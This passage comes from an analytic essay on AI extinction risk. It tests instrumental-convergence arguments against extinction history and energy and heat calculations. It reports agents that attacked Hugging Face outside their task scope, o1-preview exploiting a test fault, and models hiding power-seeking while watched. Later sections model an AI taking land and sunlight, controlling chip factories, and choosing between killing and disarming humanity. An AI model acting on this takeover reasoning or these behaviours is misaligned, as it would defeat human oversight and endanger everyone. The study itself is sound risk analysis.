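Limiting an AI's goal to one small region gives less protection than it seems to, because the AI could still use the rest of the universe to defend that region or to calculate how best to arrange it. The agent in the two-region example uses H because it cares only about the factory. The argument would fail if the agent's means were limited, for example by a strong aversion to disturbing anything outside the factory. If the aversion were part of its goal, the agent would have no reason to look for a way around it, but developers would still have to specify correctly what counts as a disturbance.

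Many everyday tasks, such as fetching milk, have an end, a time limit and little need for resources. Maximising a company's profits has no natural end. The argument that an indifferent agent would want what humans need is therefore strong for goals like maximising profits and weak for goals like fetching milk. How likely an AI is to have a dangerous goal is a separate question.

### Randomly drawn desires

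Gallow asks what follows if we know nothing about the desires of an AI, which he calls Sia. He represents her desires as a function that gives a number to every way the world could be. He treats those numbers as independent random draws with the same average, each as likely to fall a given amount above it as below it. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts in a single decision. Knowing that she is intelligent and rational gives no reason to expect her to prefer using people's atoms to leaving them alone.

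He does find three biases. If Sia has several options, and we also assume that the numbers follow a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many sequences of decisions, she is more likely than not to preserve her present desires, and she also favours choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose from four others that are equally promising in advance. Today's prize has only a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she will usually wait.

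Gallow doubts that any of this makes extinction likely. A future without people might offer Sia fewer decisions, because other agents tend to force decisions on her. An agent that prefers having more possible choices need not prefer survival, and might even favour a game of Russian roulette in which each survivor gets another choice. An outcome can also be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion may favour round ones, but any particular round number remains improbable. The bias towards keeping one's desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The extinction argument does not depend on this bias, because an agent may need energy for its current goal, whatever it wants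 later.

A defender of convergence can answer that Gallow's random desires are a poor model of indifference. Because the values Sia assigns to different worlds are independent, she almost certainly cares whether humans survive, one way or the other, whereas an indifferent agent does not. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online explanation of the thesis, considers goals with a compact description, such as making paper clips or keeping a button pressed. An agent with such a goal is indifferent to most of the world, so it can treat much more of it as a resource than Sia can. One-off decisions are also a poor test, since resources are useful mainly for what an agent can do with them later.

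This answer shows why Gallow's results do not refute the two-region model, since the agent in that model is indifferent by definition. But to apply the answer to real AI systems, we also need a reason to think they will have compact goals. Training an AI for a task may make it likely to want to do that task. Gallow mentions this possibility and sets it aside. His objection succeeds against anyone who infers catastrophe only from not knowing what an AI will want.

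### Some power and catastrophic power

Thorstad divides the convergence thesis into increasingly strong claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that many agents would pursue it. The third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would pursue it to an extent that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. He accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

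He similarly argues that an AI that valued green-tea drinking slightly too highly would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. He also thinks known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal are poor evidence of catastrophic misalignment, because many involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests those keys opened. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

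Thorstad's bank example works because he has other values to weigh against the money. An agent that gives human survival no weight lacks that restraint, so the step from seeking some power to seeking catastrophic power is much smaller. The argument then depends on premise 1. GPT-4o's refusal is some evidence against that premise, but what the model says in a conversation may differ from what it would do. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted that the company was outside the scope of their task, but continued anyway.

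*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the instrumental convergence thesis. In many situations, no relevant measure of power ranks the agent's options, so the thesis cannot help predict which one it will choose. The paper argues that the thesis is more likely to predict the behaviour of AI agents that have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. That would make it most informative in the cases that matter for extinction. The paper leaves open whether such opportunities will arise and does not try to defend the whole argument for catastrophe.

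### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument assumes that resources promote goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it therefore needs an account of promotion. He considers probabilistic accounts, on which an action promotes a goal by making its achievement more likely, and accounts based on how well the action or its result fits the goal. He concludes that neither kind supports a dangerous form of convergence.

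On the probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. An agent that already has enough steel for 100 paper clips might raise its chance of making them from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by seizing another tonne. Seizing the steel would promote the goal, but so would checking the machinery again, which might raise the chance further. An action can therefore promote a goal without being what the agent has most reason to do. Whether an action makes the goal more likely can also depend on whether we compare it with doing nothing or with the agent's best alternative.

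Benson-Tilsen and Soares can avoid the word "promotion". Their agent compares complete plans and uses the humans' region when the best plan includes doing so, whether or not that step counts as promotion on its own. This seems a good answer for an agent that chooses the best complete plan, but it doesn't explain why a system that follows habits, rules or several competing aims would seize resources because they are useful.

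### Resource-seeking in trained models

Whether trained systems behave like these idealised agents is an empirical question. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 experiment in which language models given extra training to maximise their reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. Training can evidently teach a model to seek power when doing so is rewarded. But the models may have learned only how to win that game, and the result does not show that they would gather resources in other settings.

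The Hugging Face break-in is more recent evidence, from real computer systems. It was instrumental behaviour of the kind Omohundro described, but in pursuit of a single test score. A better test of general resource-seeking would give models many unrelated tasks, make extra computing power or money available in each, and see whether they took more than the task required, including when taking it harmed someone else.

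The same paper warns that developers who penalise power-seeking whenever they notice it may end up rewarding discreet power-seeking, because power often leads to results that training rewards. A model's restraint while people were watching would then be weak evidence that it had no tendency to seek power.

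## Extinction through resource use and habitat loss

Humans have often harmed other species without caring what became of them. In some cases people used the animals themselves for meat, feathers or fur. In others they took the animals' land, or changed it until the animals could no longer live there. An advanced AI could in principle do either to people, but habitat loss is by far the more serious danger because human bodies contain so little energy and material.

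### Three species that people used up

Steller's sea cow, a giant relative of the dugong, lived in shallow water and fed mainly on kelp. In 1741 a shipwrecked Russian expedition found large numbers of them around the Commander Islands, east of Kamchatka. Fur traders who came to hunt sea otters killed the sea cows for food, and by 1768 there were none left. Turvey and Risley estimate in *Modelling the extinction of Steller's sea cow* that the hunters took sea cows at over seven times the sustainable rate and wasted much of what they killed.

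The fur trade might have wiped out Steller's sea cow even if the traders hadn't hunted it for food. Sea cows ate kelp, and a reef without sea otters can lose its kelp within a few years because otters eat the sea urchins that graze on it. *Sea otters, kelp forests, and the extinction of Steller's sea cow* (Estes, Burdin and Doak, 2016) notes that hunters reportedly took 8,226 otters from the Commander Islands, only 25 of them after 1753. When otters declined at a similar rate in the nearby Aleutian Islands in the 1990s, kelp density fell tenfold. The paper infers that the Commander Islands' kelp collapsed around 1750. In its simulation of a herd of 1,500 sea cows with death rates like those of starving dugongs, an average of one animal was left by 1768.

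Turvey and Risley think the loss of the otters is unlikely to have contributed to the sea cow's extinction. The question is still open, because nobody recorded the state of the kelp at the time and because the two argue that the original herd must have been larger than earlier researchers supposed. On either account, the traders had come for otters. If Estes and colleagues are right, a hunter who never saw a sea cow could still have helped to exterminate the species by killing otters.

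Researchers also disagree about how healthy the species was beforehand. *Steller's sea cow genome suggests this species began going extinct* reports that the last population had little genetic diversity, and argues that the species was declining before people reached the region. A reply, *Steller's sea cow uncertain history illustrates importance of ecological context*, points out that deep channels had always separated this population from the others, which would make it a poor guide to the species as a whole.

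The great auk was a large flightless seabird that bred on islands across the North Atlantic and probably numbered in the millions. People had eaten great auks since prehistoric times, but the killing intensified around 1500, when European fishing fleets reached Newfoundland, and again in the late 1700s, when hunters began to supply the feather trade. In June 1844, on the Icelandic island of Eldey, hunters killed the last reliably recorded breeding pair for a museum collection. A few birds may have survived elsewhere. *When dates disagree* (Snyderman, Burgio and colleagues, 2026) estimates from sighting records that the species lasted until about 1860 in the north-west Atlantic, although any date from 1825 to 1867 would fit the model.

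In *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk*, Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues (2019) tested whether hunting alone could have wiped out the species. DNA from 41 birds showed no sign of a decline before intensive hunting began. They also simulated a population of 2 million, making generous assumptions about how well the birds bred. The population survived when hunters killed 180,000 birds a year, but died out within 350 years in every run when they killed 210,000 birds and took about 26,000 eggs a year. One contemporary report describes two boats killing about 1,000 great auks in half an hour. At that rate, 400 ships could have killed 200,000 birds a year by each hunting for half an hour, and their crews had no way of knowing how close they were to killing enough birds to wipe out the species.

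The passenger pigeon was once the world's most abundant land bird, numbering three to five billion. Nesting in colonies of millions protected it, because local predators could eat only a small share of the birds. According to *Gone forever* (Blockstein and Tordoff, 1985), the telegraph and the railway removed that protection. About a thousand professional hunters could hear of a colony, travel to it and send the birds to city markets within days. At Petoskey, Michigan, in 1878, the railway shipped 1.5 million dead pigeons in three months, and as many as 10 million may have died at that one nesting.

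Blockstein and Tordoff doubt that hunters could have killed all the adult passenger pigeons. They argue that the birds failed to replace themselves for about twenty years because hunters took most of the young from the nests and shooting drove many parents to abandon their eggs. The last known colony formed in 1887 and broke up about two weeks later. The last known bird, Martha, died in Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914, according to the Natural History Museum's *Passenger pigeon*. Scientific American's *3 Billion to Zero* reports another explanation, that natural population swings combined with hunting and forest clearance. Whatever the exact causes, a species can die out without anyone killing its last members if they can no longer raise young.

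### Why hunting continues when few animals are left

The great auk simulation assumes that hunters kill the same number every year, however few birds remain. That needs explaining, because hunting usually becomes unprofitable long before the last animal is dead. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006), in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, start from a standard model in which a day's hunting catches qx animals, where x is the size of the population and q measures how easy the animals are to catch. If each animal sells for p and a day's hunting costs c, hunting pays only while

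pqx > c

Suppose that a day's hunting costs £100, an animal sells for £20, and a hunter catches 1% of the remaining animals each day (q = 0.01). With 1,000 animals left, he catches ten a day and makes a profit of £100. With 500 left he breaks even, and with 100 left he catches one a day and loses £80. Hunters give up, and the population can recover.

This brake fails if the price rises quickly enough as the animals become rarer. With 100 animals left, a price above £100 would keep hunting profitable, and with ten left it would have to be above £1,000. Collectors sometimes pay such premiums. Courchamp and colleagues suggest the great auk as a possible example, since museums and ornithologists wanted specimens more once the bird was scarce. They also looked at 89 species that appeared in records of illegal trade and had moved into the strictest category of international protection. Illegal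 trade in 23 of them peaked around the time of the change, perhaps because the new status drew attention to their rarity.

The cost of finding rare animals also stops protecting them if something else pays for the trip. A hunter who earns £100 a day from a common species has already covered his costs, so he will take a rare animal whenever he comes across one, even at the old price of £20. Sea otter pelts, for example, paid for the voyages on which traders ate the last sea cows. Branch, Lobo and Purcell argue in *Opportunistic exploitation* that this is an overlooked route to extinction. In Thurner, Converse and Branch's model (*Modeling opportunistic exploitation*, 2021), the danger is greatest for valuable, rare species that live alongside abundant, cheap ones. *Multiple co-occurring bioeconomic drivers of overexploitation can accelerate rare species extinction risk* (2023) points out that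 a species can face this danger and a price that rises with rarity at the same time.

Trade can drive a species towards extinction even when nobody trades in that species. *Trading species to extinction* gives the example of the vaquita, a small porpoise found only in Mexican waters, which is close to extinction because it drowns in illegal nets set for a fish called the totoaba.

An indifferent AI would not value people more as they became rarer, as collectors do with rare species. If it wanted people only for their bodies, it would stop once reaching the remaining people took more resources than their bodies provided, as the standard model predicts for hunters. People would be in more danger if their deaths were a side effect, like those of the vaquita, a porpoise that drowns in nets set for other species. An AI that took land or sunlight for a project of its own could destroy the last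 survivors' means of living, because the project would be worthwhile even if it gained nothing from their deaths.

### The species-area relation

Larger areas usually contain more species, and ecologists describe the pattern with the equation

S = cA^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, c depends on the region and the kind of organism, and z measures how steeply the number of species rises with area. If A shrinks to a tenth of its former size and z is 0.25, a typical value, the fraction of species that can remain is

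0.1^0.25 ≈ 0.56

so the loss of 90 per cent of the habitat eventually costs about 44 per cent of the species. Losing the first half costs only about 16 per cent. The damage per hectare grows as the habitat shrinks, which means that a long period of clearance with few extinctions is little comfort. The answer also depends a good deal on z: the same 90 per cent loss would cost about 29 per cent of species if z were 0.15, and 55 per cent if it were 0.35.

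The species-area equation is a rough guide. *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (He and Hubbell, 2011) argues that the curve is based on how much land you have to search to find the first member of a species, and that more land than this must be cleared to remove the last one. Extinctions also depend on whether the species live elsewhere. People cleared much of the forest of eastern North America, yet only four of its roughly 200 bird species died out, including the passenger pigeon. *Forest losses predict bird extinctions in eastern North America* (Pimm and Askins, 1995) explains that at most 28 of those species lived nowhere else, so the rest would have survived even if the whole forest had been cleared.

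Humans live on every continent, so they would be very hard to exterminate by clearing any one region. Their wide range would not protect them if the damage were equally widespread. The species-area relation can't be used to estimate how much land humans could lose and still survive, because it predicts how many species survive, and the survival of a single species depends on what that species needs.

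### Extinction debt

Species rarely disappear as soon as their habitat does. A long-lived tree may stand for centuries in a patch of forest too small for its seedlings to replace it. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for the species that are still alive but can no longer persist. If the equation predicts that 56 of a forest's 100 species can remain, and 10 have vanished so far, the debt is 34 species. Brooks, Pimm and Oyugi estimated in *Time Lag between Deforestation and Bird Extinction in Tropical Forest Fragments* (1999) that patches of about 1,000 hectares take roughly 50 years to lose half the bird species they will eventually lose.

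Habitat loss can drive even common species to extinction. *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994), by Tilman and colleagues, introduced the term "extinction debt" with a mathematical model. In that model, the species that dominate the surviving patches can be the first to die out, because they are slow to colonise new ones.

People could face an extinction debt too. If an AI ruined most farmland, people might live on stored food for a time, but that would be poor evidence that they could survive permanently. Restoring the farmland might still prevent extinction, as restoring habitat sometimes saves a doomed species, but people could do this only if they still controlled the land.

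### What has caused extinctions, and what threatens species now

Invasive species, which people introduce to new places where they spread and do damage, have played a large part in past extinctions. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature for governments, reported in 2023 that invasive species had contributed to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions and were the only cause of 16 per cent. Many of the extinct species lived on islands and had no defences against rats, cats or new diseases. About 95 per cent of the bird species that have died out since the late fifteenth century were island species.

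Living species face different threats. In its 2019 global assessment, IPBES estimated that about a million species were threatened with extinction. It ranked changes in land and sea use as the most damaging influence on nature over the previous half-century, followed by direct exploitation such as hunting and fishing, then climate change, pollution and invasive species. In the oceans, fishing has done the most harm. Saban and Wiens drew a similar contrast in *Unpacking the extinction crisis* (2025), a study of plant and animal extinctions over the past 500 years. Most of these extinctions were on islands, often because of invasive species, whereas on continents habitat loss was the main cause and is also the main threat today. They warn against projecting the past pattern into the future.

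By October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list of endangered species, had assessed 172,620 species and classed 48,646 of them as threatened. By its count, 164 bird species have died out since 1500 and about 11 per cent of all bird species (1,258) are threatened.

The sailors who let rats ashore were mostly careless, and they wanted nothing from the islands' birds. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be an organism or machine that copied itself and spread beyond the place where it was useful. But the argument about AI is mostly about habitat loss, which now threatens animals on continents because people have other uses for the land.

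### How much energy living things contain

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would have a use for living things because there is "lots of energy in the biosphere". He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere would yield about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight from the same area, but says he has not checked the figure for years.

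It is possible to check it roughly. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Their dry weight is about twice that, and burning dry plant matter releases about 18 million joules per kilogram, so the total is

1.1 × 10^15 kg × 1.8 × 10^7 J/kg ≈ 2 × 10^22 J

The Earth intercepts about 1.74 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or 1.5 × 10^22 joules a day. All the living matter on the planet contains about as much energy as a day and a third of that sunlight, or two and a half days of the sunlight that reaches the ground. Most living matter is on land, where it contains about as much energy as seven days of the sunlight that reaches the ground. Soares's figure is therefore too high for the planet as a whole but about right for well-forested land.

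Human bodies contain much less. Taking 500 million joules as a generous average, most of it in fat, 8.3 billion people would yield

8.3 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^8 J ≈ 4 × 10^18 J

which is about 24 seconds of the sunlight that the Earth intercepts. Each body would supply about as much energy as 15 litres of petrol, and an AI could easily spend more than that on catching somebody who was running away. As raw material, people are no more attractive. Together they weigh less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth, and they consist mainly of common elements such as oxygen, carbon and hydrogen.

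The biosphere as a whole could be worth burning for an AI that was short of energy. It would supply the world's current energy use, about 20 terawatts, for about 30 years. An AI that had mastered nuclear fusion would have little reason to burn it, because the heavy hydrogen in the oceans could in principle supply hundreds of millions of times as much energy. Yudkowsky's remark that you are made of atoms the AI can use for something else describes indifference well, but people's atoms are among the least valuable things an AI could take from them. It would gain far more from the land they live on, the energy supply that keeps them alive and the sunlight that grows their food.

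### Land for solar power

An AI that used 20 terawatts of solar power would need about 540,000 square kilometres of panels, slightly more than the area of Spain. Sunlight at ground level averages about 185 watts per square metre over day and night, and a panel that converts 20 per cent of it yields 37 watts. After five doublings of power use, the panels would cover about 17 million square kilometres, roughly the area of all the world's cropland. After eight, they would cover almost as much as all the land on Earth. These figures exclude the gaps between panels, which take up considerable space in real solar farms.

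An AI could avoid farmland at first by putting panels in deserts or over the sea, or by using more efficient panels, but each of these would delay the conflict by only a few doublings. Panels that turned all the sunlight hitting them into electricity, for example, would delay it by a little over two. People would be competing for the same land, and an AI that owned most of the economy could outbid them for it without seizing anything.

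### Waste heat

Fission or fusion would spare most of the land but warm the planet. Almost all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface, and radiates nearly the same amount, which corresponds to a temperature of about 255 kelvin as seen from space. The greenhouse effect keeps the surface about 33 °C warmer than that.

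Start with 20 terawatts and double it ten times. The result is about 20,500 terawatts, which adds 40 watts to every square metre of the Earth's surface. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the new temperature is

255 × ((240 + 40) / 240)^(1/4) ≈ 265 kelvin

The Earth has to warm by about 10 °C to get rid of the extra heat.

| Doublings | Power (terawatts) | Added heat (watts per square metre) | Warming before feedbacks |
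|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C |
| 5 | 640 | 1.3 | 0.3 °C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 2.6 °C |
| 9 | 10,240 | 20 | 5 °C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 40 | 10 °C |
| 11 | 40,960 | 80 | 19 °C |
| 12 | 81,920 | 161 | 35 °C |

The calculation assumes that machines release all this heat on Earth, that it spreads evenly, that the surface warms as much as the temperature seen from space, and that the climate has had time to adjust, which takes decades or longer because the oceans warm slowly. It also assumes that the Earth keeps reflecting the same share of sunlight. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. For small changes, these feedbacks multiply warming by about two and a half. That figure is unreliable for a change this large, but the 10 °C estimate is more likely too low than too high.

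This growth would be extreme by present standards. At 2 per cent growth a year, energy use would take about 350 years to double ten times. If machines could build more machines and power stations quickly enough to double output every year, it would take ten years. The last doubling would add as much heat as all the earlier growth combined, so a civilisation could still be fairly comfortable two or three doublings before disaster.

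Warming of 10 °C would be terrible, but some people would probably survive. Sherwood and Huber found in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010) that after 11 or 12 °C of warming, most people would live in regions where the human body could not always shed its heat, even in the shade. Colder regions would remain habitable for longer. One or two further doublings would probably end farming almost everywhere, but many machines would still work.

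An AI could avoid the warming if it had any reason to. To cancel 40 watts per square metre, the Earth would have to reflect about 41 per cent of sunlight instead of 29 per cent, which an AI with that much industry could probably arrange. It could also build its factories elsewhere. Human survival would then depend on whether the AI would give up even a little for the sake of people. A commenter on Soares's post considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth much more important, and more plausible, than any project to enclose the Sun. That seems right, because the waste-heat case requires only ordinary physics and growth that continues for long enough.

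### Taking the Sun's light

The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm) to get more energy than the Earth could supply. Soares writes that the biosphere would then freeze, so the AI would not have to touch anyone to kill them.

The Earth could freeze if the AI stored the energy it collected from the Sun or directed its waste heat elsewhere. Otherwise, a complete shell of collectors inside the Earth's orbit could still send the Earth about as much energy as before, because the collectors would absorb sunlight and eventually give off the same energy as infrared radiation. Farming would fail whatever the temperature, because plants can't grow on infrared.

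Solar collectors could also be dangerous if they covered only part of the Sun. Collectors orbiting in the same plane as the Earth could block sunlight from reaching it while radiating most of their waste heat in other directions. If they blocked a tenth of that sunlight, the Earth would cool by about 7 °C before feedbacks, slightly more than the difference between today's average temperature and that of the last ice age.

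All this assumes that an AI would go on expanding for long enough to use most of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky acknowledges this assumption in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* and gives two reasons for it. First, if OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Second, training an AI to solve harder problems tends to make it more persistent. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into a server and find a secret text. A fault in the test stopped the server from starting. The model found a second fault, used it to start a new copy of the server, and made the copy output the text.

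In the test, the model persisted with one small task, and it had no use for more resources once it had the text. Yudkowsky's point about commercial selection is stronger. Companies compete to build more capable systems, and one expansive AI would be enough to use up the sunlight. But companies also want products that stop when told to, so competition also gives them some reason to select against an AI that keeps expanding.

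### Resources in space

Soares argues that an indifferent AI can take resources from both Earth and space, in response to the objection that it would find far more energy and material in space. He and Benson-Tilsen make the same point with their model.

That reply is sound, but it assumes that the AI would gain more from collecting resources than it would use up in collecting them and overcoming human resistance. This is plausible for land and sunlight but doubtful for individual human bodies. The reply also assumes that the AI has enough machines for both jobs, which it may not have at first.

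Soares argues that an AI would hurry because the universe is expanding, which puts more galaxies permanently out of reach as time passes. Any energy that let the AI launch its probes sooner would let it reach some galaxies it would otherwise lose. Burning the biosphere would help very little once the AI had a Dyson swarm, because the Sun gives off as much energy in about 50 millionths of a second. Biomass could therefore speed up the AI's expansion only early on, while the AI is still short of power, whereas the argument about sunlight also applies later.

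An AI would probably expand on Earth first and into the rest of the solar system later, because it would already be here, along with mines, factories and power lines. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity also takes at least 62 million joules, before any losses in the rocket. If the AI's output doubled every year, only three years would separate the 5 °C and 35 °C rows of the table, so even a short delay in moving industry into space could be fatal to people. If it moved industry early, the waste-heat danger might never arise.

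Competition between AIs could determine which of these happens. The commenter on Soares's post thinks people are more likely to die in a struggle between powerful AIs than purely as a by-product of an AI gathering resources. An AI with no rivals could wait a few days and eventually control almost as much, but an AI with rivals could end up with a much smaller share if it waited. Soares doubts that such struggles would last long, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the winner would have plenty of time and would lose very little by leaving the Earth until last.

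## Extermination of an obstacle, and whether anyone would survive

An AI that could leave the Earth's resources until last might still act against people early if it expected them to get in its way. Humans have often tried to exterminate animals and diseases for that reason. Most of these campaigns cleared a region or made the target rarer, and very few eliminated it everywhere.

### Bounties on wolves and thylacines

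In 1630 the Massachusetts Bay Colony offered a bounty for each wolf killed. Other colonies and states followed, mainly to protect livestock, and in 1915 the federal government began employing its own hunters. By 1960 almost all the wolves left in the United States outside Alaska lived in northern Minnesota and on Isle Royale in Lake Superior. The campaign had taken more than three centuries, and the species survived because many wolves also lived in Alaska, Canada and Eurasia.

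The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, had no such refuge. By the time British settlers arrived in 1803, this striped, dog-like marsupial lived only in Tasmania. The settlers blamed it for killing their sheep. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Extinction of thylacine*, farm owners were pooling money for bounties by 1830, and in 1888 the Tasmanian government added its own, paying £1 for an adult and 10 shillings for a juvenile. Feral dogs and poor management caused most of the sheep losses. The farmers also hated and feared the thylacine, so this is not a pure example of killing as a means. But they could have made the mistake about the sheep without hating the animal, and an AI that overestimated the threat from people could make a similar one.

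Paddle (2012), in *The thylacine's last straw*, counted 2,209 thylacines on which the government paid bounties before it ended the scheme in 1909. It paid for about 115 a year in the 1890s, 168 in 1901 and only two in the first half of 1909. The last known thylacine died in Hobart Zoo in 1936, although the Natural History Museum thinks some probably survived in the wild until the 1980s or later.

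Paddle argues that an epidemic caused much of the thylacine's decline. At Woolnorth, a large property in the north-west, hunters killed or captured 66 thylacines in the ten years from 1874 and 29 in the next ten. The total then rose to 55, including 28 in 1900 and 1901. The property still employed only one part-time thylacine hunter at a time and paid the same bounty, so Paddle infers that sick animals had become easier to catch. Melbourne Zoo held or bought 19 thylacines between August 1900 and March 1902, and by December 1902 the disease had killed all but one.

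These records are good evidence that an epidemic occurred, but they don't show how many wild thylacines it killed. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* calls the case for disease anecdotal and notes that a distemper virus would be unlikely to survive in museum skins or bones, so distemper would be hard to confirm.

Prowse, Johnson and colleagues simulated the thylacine's extinction by computer in *No need for disease*. When they modelled the thylacine alone, it died out only if they assumed heavy hunting, a small starting population or slow breeding, even with an epidemic from 1906 to 1909. They then added the decline of its prey, kangaroos and wallabies, which people were hunting and which had to compete with millions of sheep for food. In this version the thylacine readily died out without disease. That shows an epidemic was not necessary, though there may still have been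 one.

The bounties were therefore probably not enough by themselves to wipe out the thylacine. Sheep farming had also reduced its food supply as a side effect, so the population could no longer replace the animals that hunters killed. The government had no need to find the last survivors, since a handful of thylacines could do little harm to the island's sheep.

### Diseases and the screwworm

People have a much stronger reason to eliminate every case of a contagious disease, because one missed case can start another epidemic. Even so, *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a review of eradication efforts up to 2013, counts only two successes, smallpox in humans and rinderpest (cattle plague) in animals. Both had vaccines that didn't need refrigeration.

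Before the smallpox campaign, health organisations had tried and failed to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* puts the cost of the malaria campaign at more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975. The World Health Assembly approved a ten-year smallpox plan in 1966 with two votes to spare. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The global rinderpest programme began in 1994, after decades of regional vaccination. According to *The niche reduction approach*, the United Nations announced its success in June 2011, ten years after the last recorded case.

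A single injection of penicillin cures yaws, a bacterial infection that damages skin and bone, and mass treatment from the 1950s almost eliminated it. But health officials turned to other emergencies before finishing the campaign, and the disease returned in several countries (Rinaldi, 2008, *Yaws*). The campaign against Guinea worm, a parasite, cut cases by more than 99 per cent after 1986 but had still not finished by 2013.

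The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. Officials fight it by releasing sterile males. A female mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male produces no young. The US Department of Agriculture dates the fly's eradication from the United States to 1966 (Craw, *Flesh-eating screwworm found in Texas, sparking fears for U.S. cattle*). Later work pushed the fly back as far as Panama, where officials contained it until late 2024. The United States had meanwhile closed its own breeding plants for sterile flies, which left one in Panama (WTOP, *Screwworm fly detected in Texas decades after cattle threat was largely eradicated*, 2026).

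In June 2026 the fly was found in a Texas calf. By then officials were releasing about 4 million sterile flies a week near the Mexican border and had begun building a $750 million plant that could produce up to 300 million a week, according to Texas Public Radio's *Here's what officials are doing to stop the spread* (2026). The fly had never disappeared from South America. Whoever clears a species from one region must guard the border for as long as the species survives elsewhere, and that continuing cost is a reason to exterminate it everywhere.

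### Why the last individuals cost most to reach

In the standard model of hunting, a hunter who catches 1 per cent of the remaining animals a day needs a tenth of a day to catch the first of 1,000 animals and 100 days to catch the last. Killing all of them takes

(1/0.01) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000) ≈ 749 days

and the last ten account for 293 of those days. The final 1 per cent of the animals therefore take 39 per cent of the effort. In practice the share is likely to be higher, because hunters tend to kill the most accessible animals first and the survivors live in the places that are hardest to search.

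A bounty pays the same for the last animal as for the first, so hunters give up before they have killed every animal. A government can pay people to keep searching, but it must keep funding searches that find almost nothing.

Many of the difficulties disease campaigns face are political. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) examines how the smallpox programme dealt with seven challenges, including gaining international support, raising money and winning over local communities. An AI would not need to persuade donors that the last few cases still mattered, so the failure of so many campaigns is less reassuring than it looks. But human survivors would be much harder to find than thylacines, because they would know that something was hunting them and could move, hide and warn one another.

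### People as a source of rival AIs

People might obstruct an AI by switching it off or by building another AI with different goals. The second possibility could still threaten an AI that had already made itself impossible to switch off. A society that has built one advanced AI has the knowledge and factories to build another, which might be able to compete with the first even if humans could not.

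This gives an AI a reason to act before a rival exists, but killing people would not remove a rival that was already running. Killing them would also be unnecessary if the AI could stop them from building a rival. Training an advanced AI requires specialised chips, large data centres, plenty of electricity and skilled staff. An AI that controlled the chip factories and data centres could let billions of people live with little risk that they would build a rival.

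Survivors would also be a less immediate threat to the AI than a missed case of smallpox is to an eradication campaign, because someone with smallpox can infect others within weeks. A few thousand people on remote islands would have to rebuild an industrial economy before they could make an advanced chip. That would probably take generations, and the AI could monitor them throughout, so it would have no urgent need to find every island.

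### Whether the AI would need to kill

Suppose that an AI can either kill everyone, at cost c_k, or permanently take away people's ability to interfere, at cost c_d, which includes the cost of guarding against them afterwards. Killing everyone leaves no chance that humans will stop it. Disarming them leaves a small chance, r. If L is what the AI would lose by being stopped, killing is the better choice when

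c_k − c_d < rL

Suppose an AI would lose a million units of value if the people it controls managed to stop it. If the chance of that is one in 100,000, the AI would give up to 10 units more to kill everyone than to keep them under control. If it can reduce that chance to one in a billion, it would give up no more than an extra thousandth of a unit. The AI therefore gains less from exterminating people as it gets better at controlling them.

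However, if killing people takes fewer resources than disarming them, the left-hand side is negative and the AI has a reason to kill even if r is zero. Killing might take fewer resources early in a conflict, while people are still fighting the AI for control of the factories. It might also take fewer later, if guarding billions of people for centuries required a lot of resources, as guarding a border against the screwworm has.

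Human conquerors have usually found it easier to leave most people alive. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), published by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for more attention to such risks, gives the example of the Netherlands. The country surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. The example shows that taking control can require far fewer deaths than wiping out a population, though the figure leaves out soldiers who died in the fighting. The Dutch also surrendered because they expected most people to survive it, and people who expected extermination would have no reason to give up.

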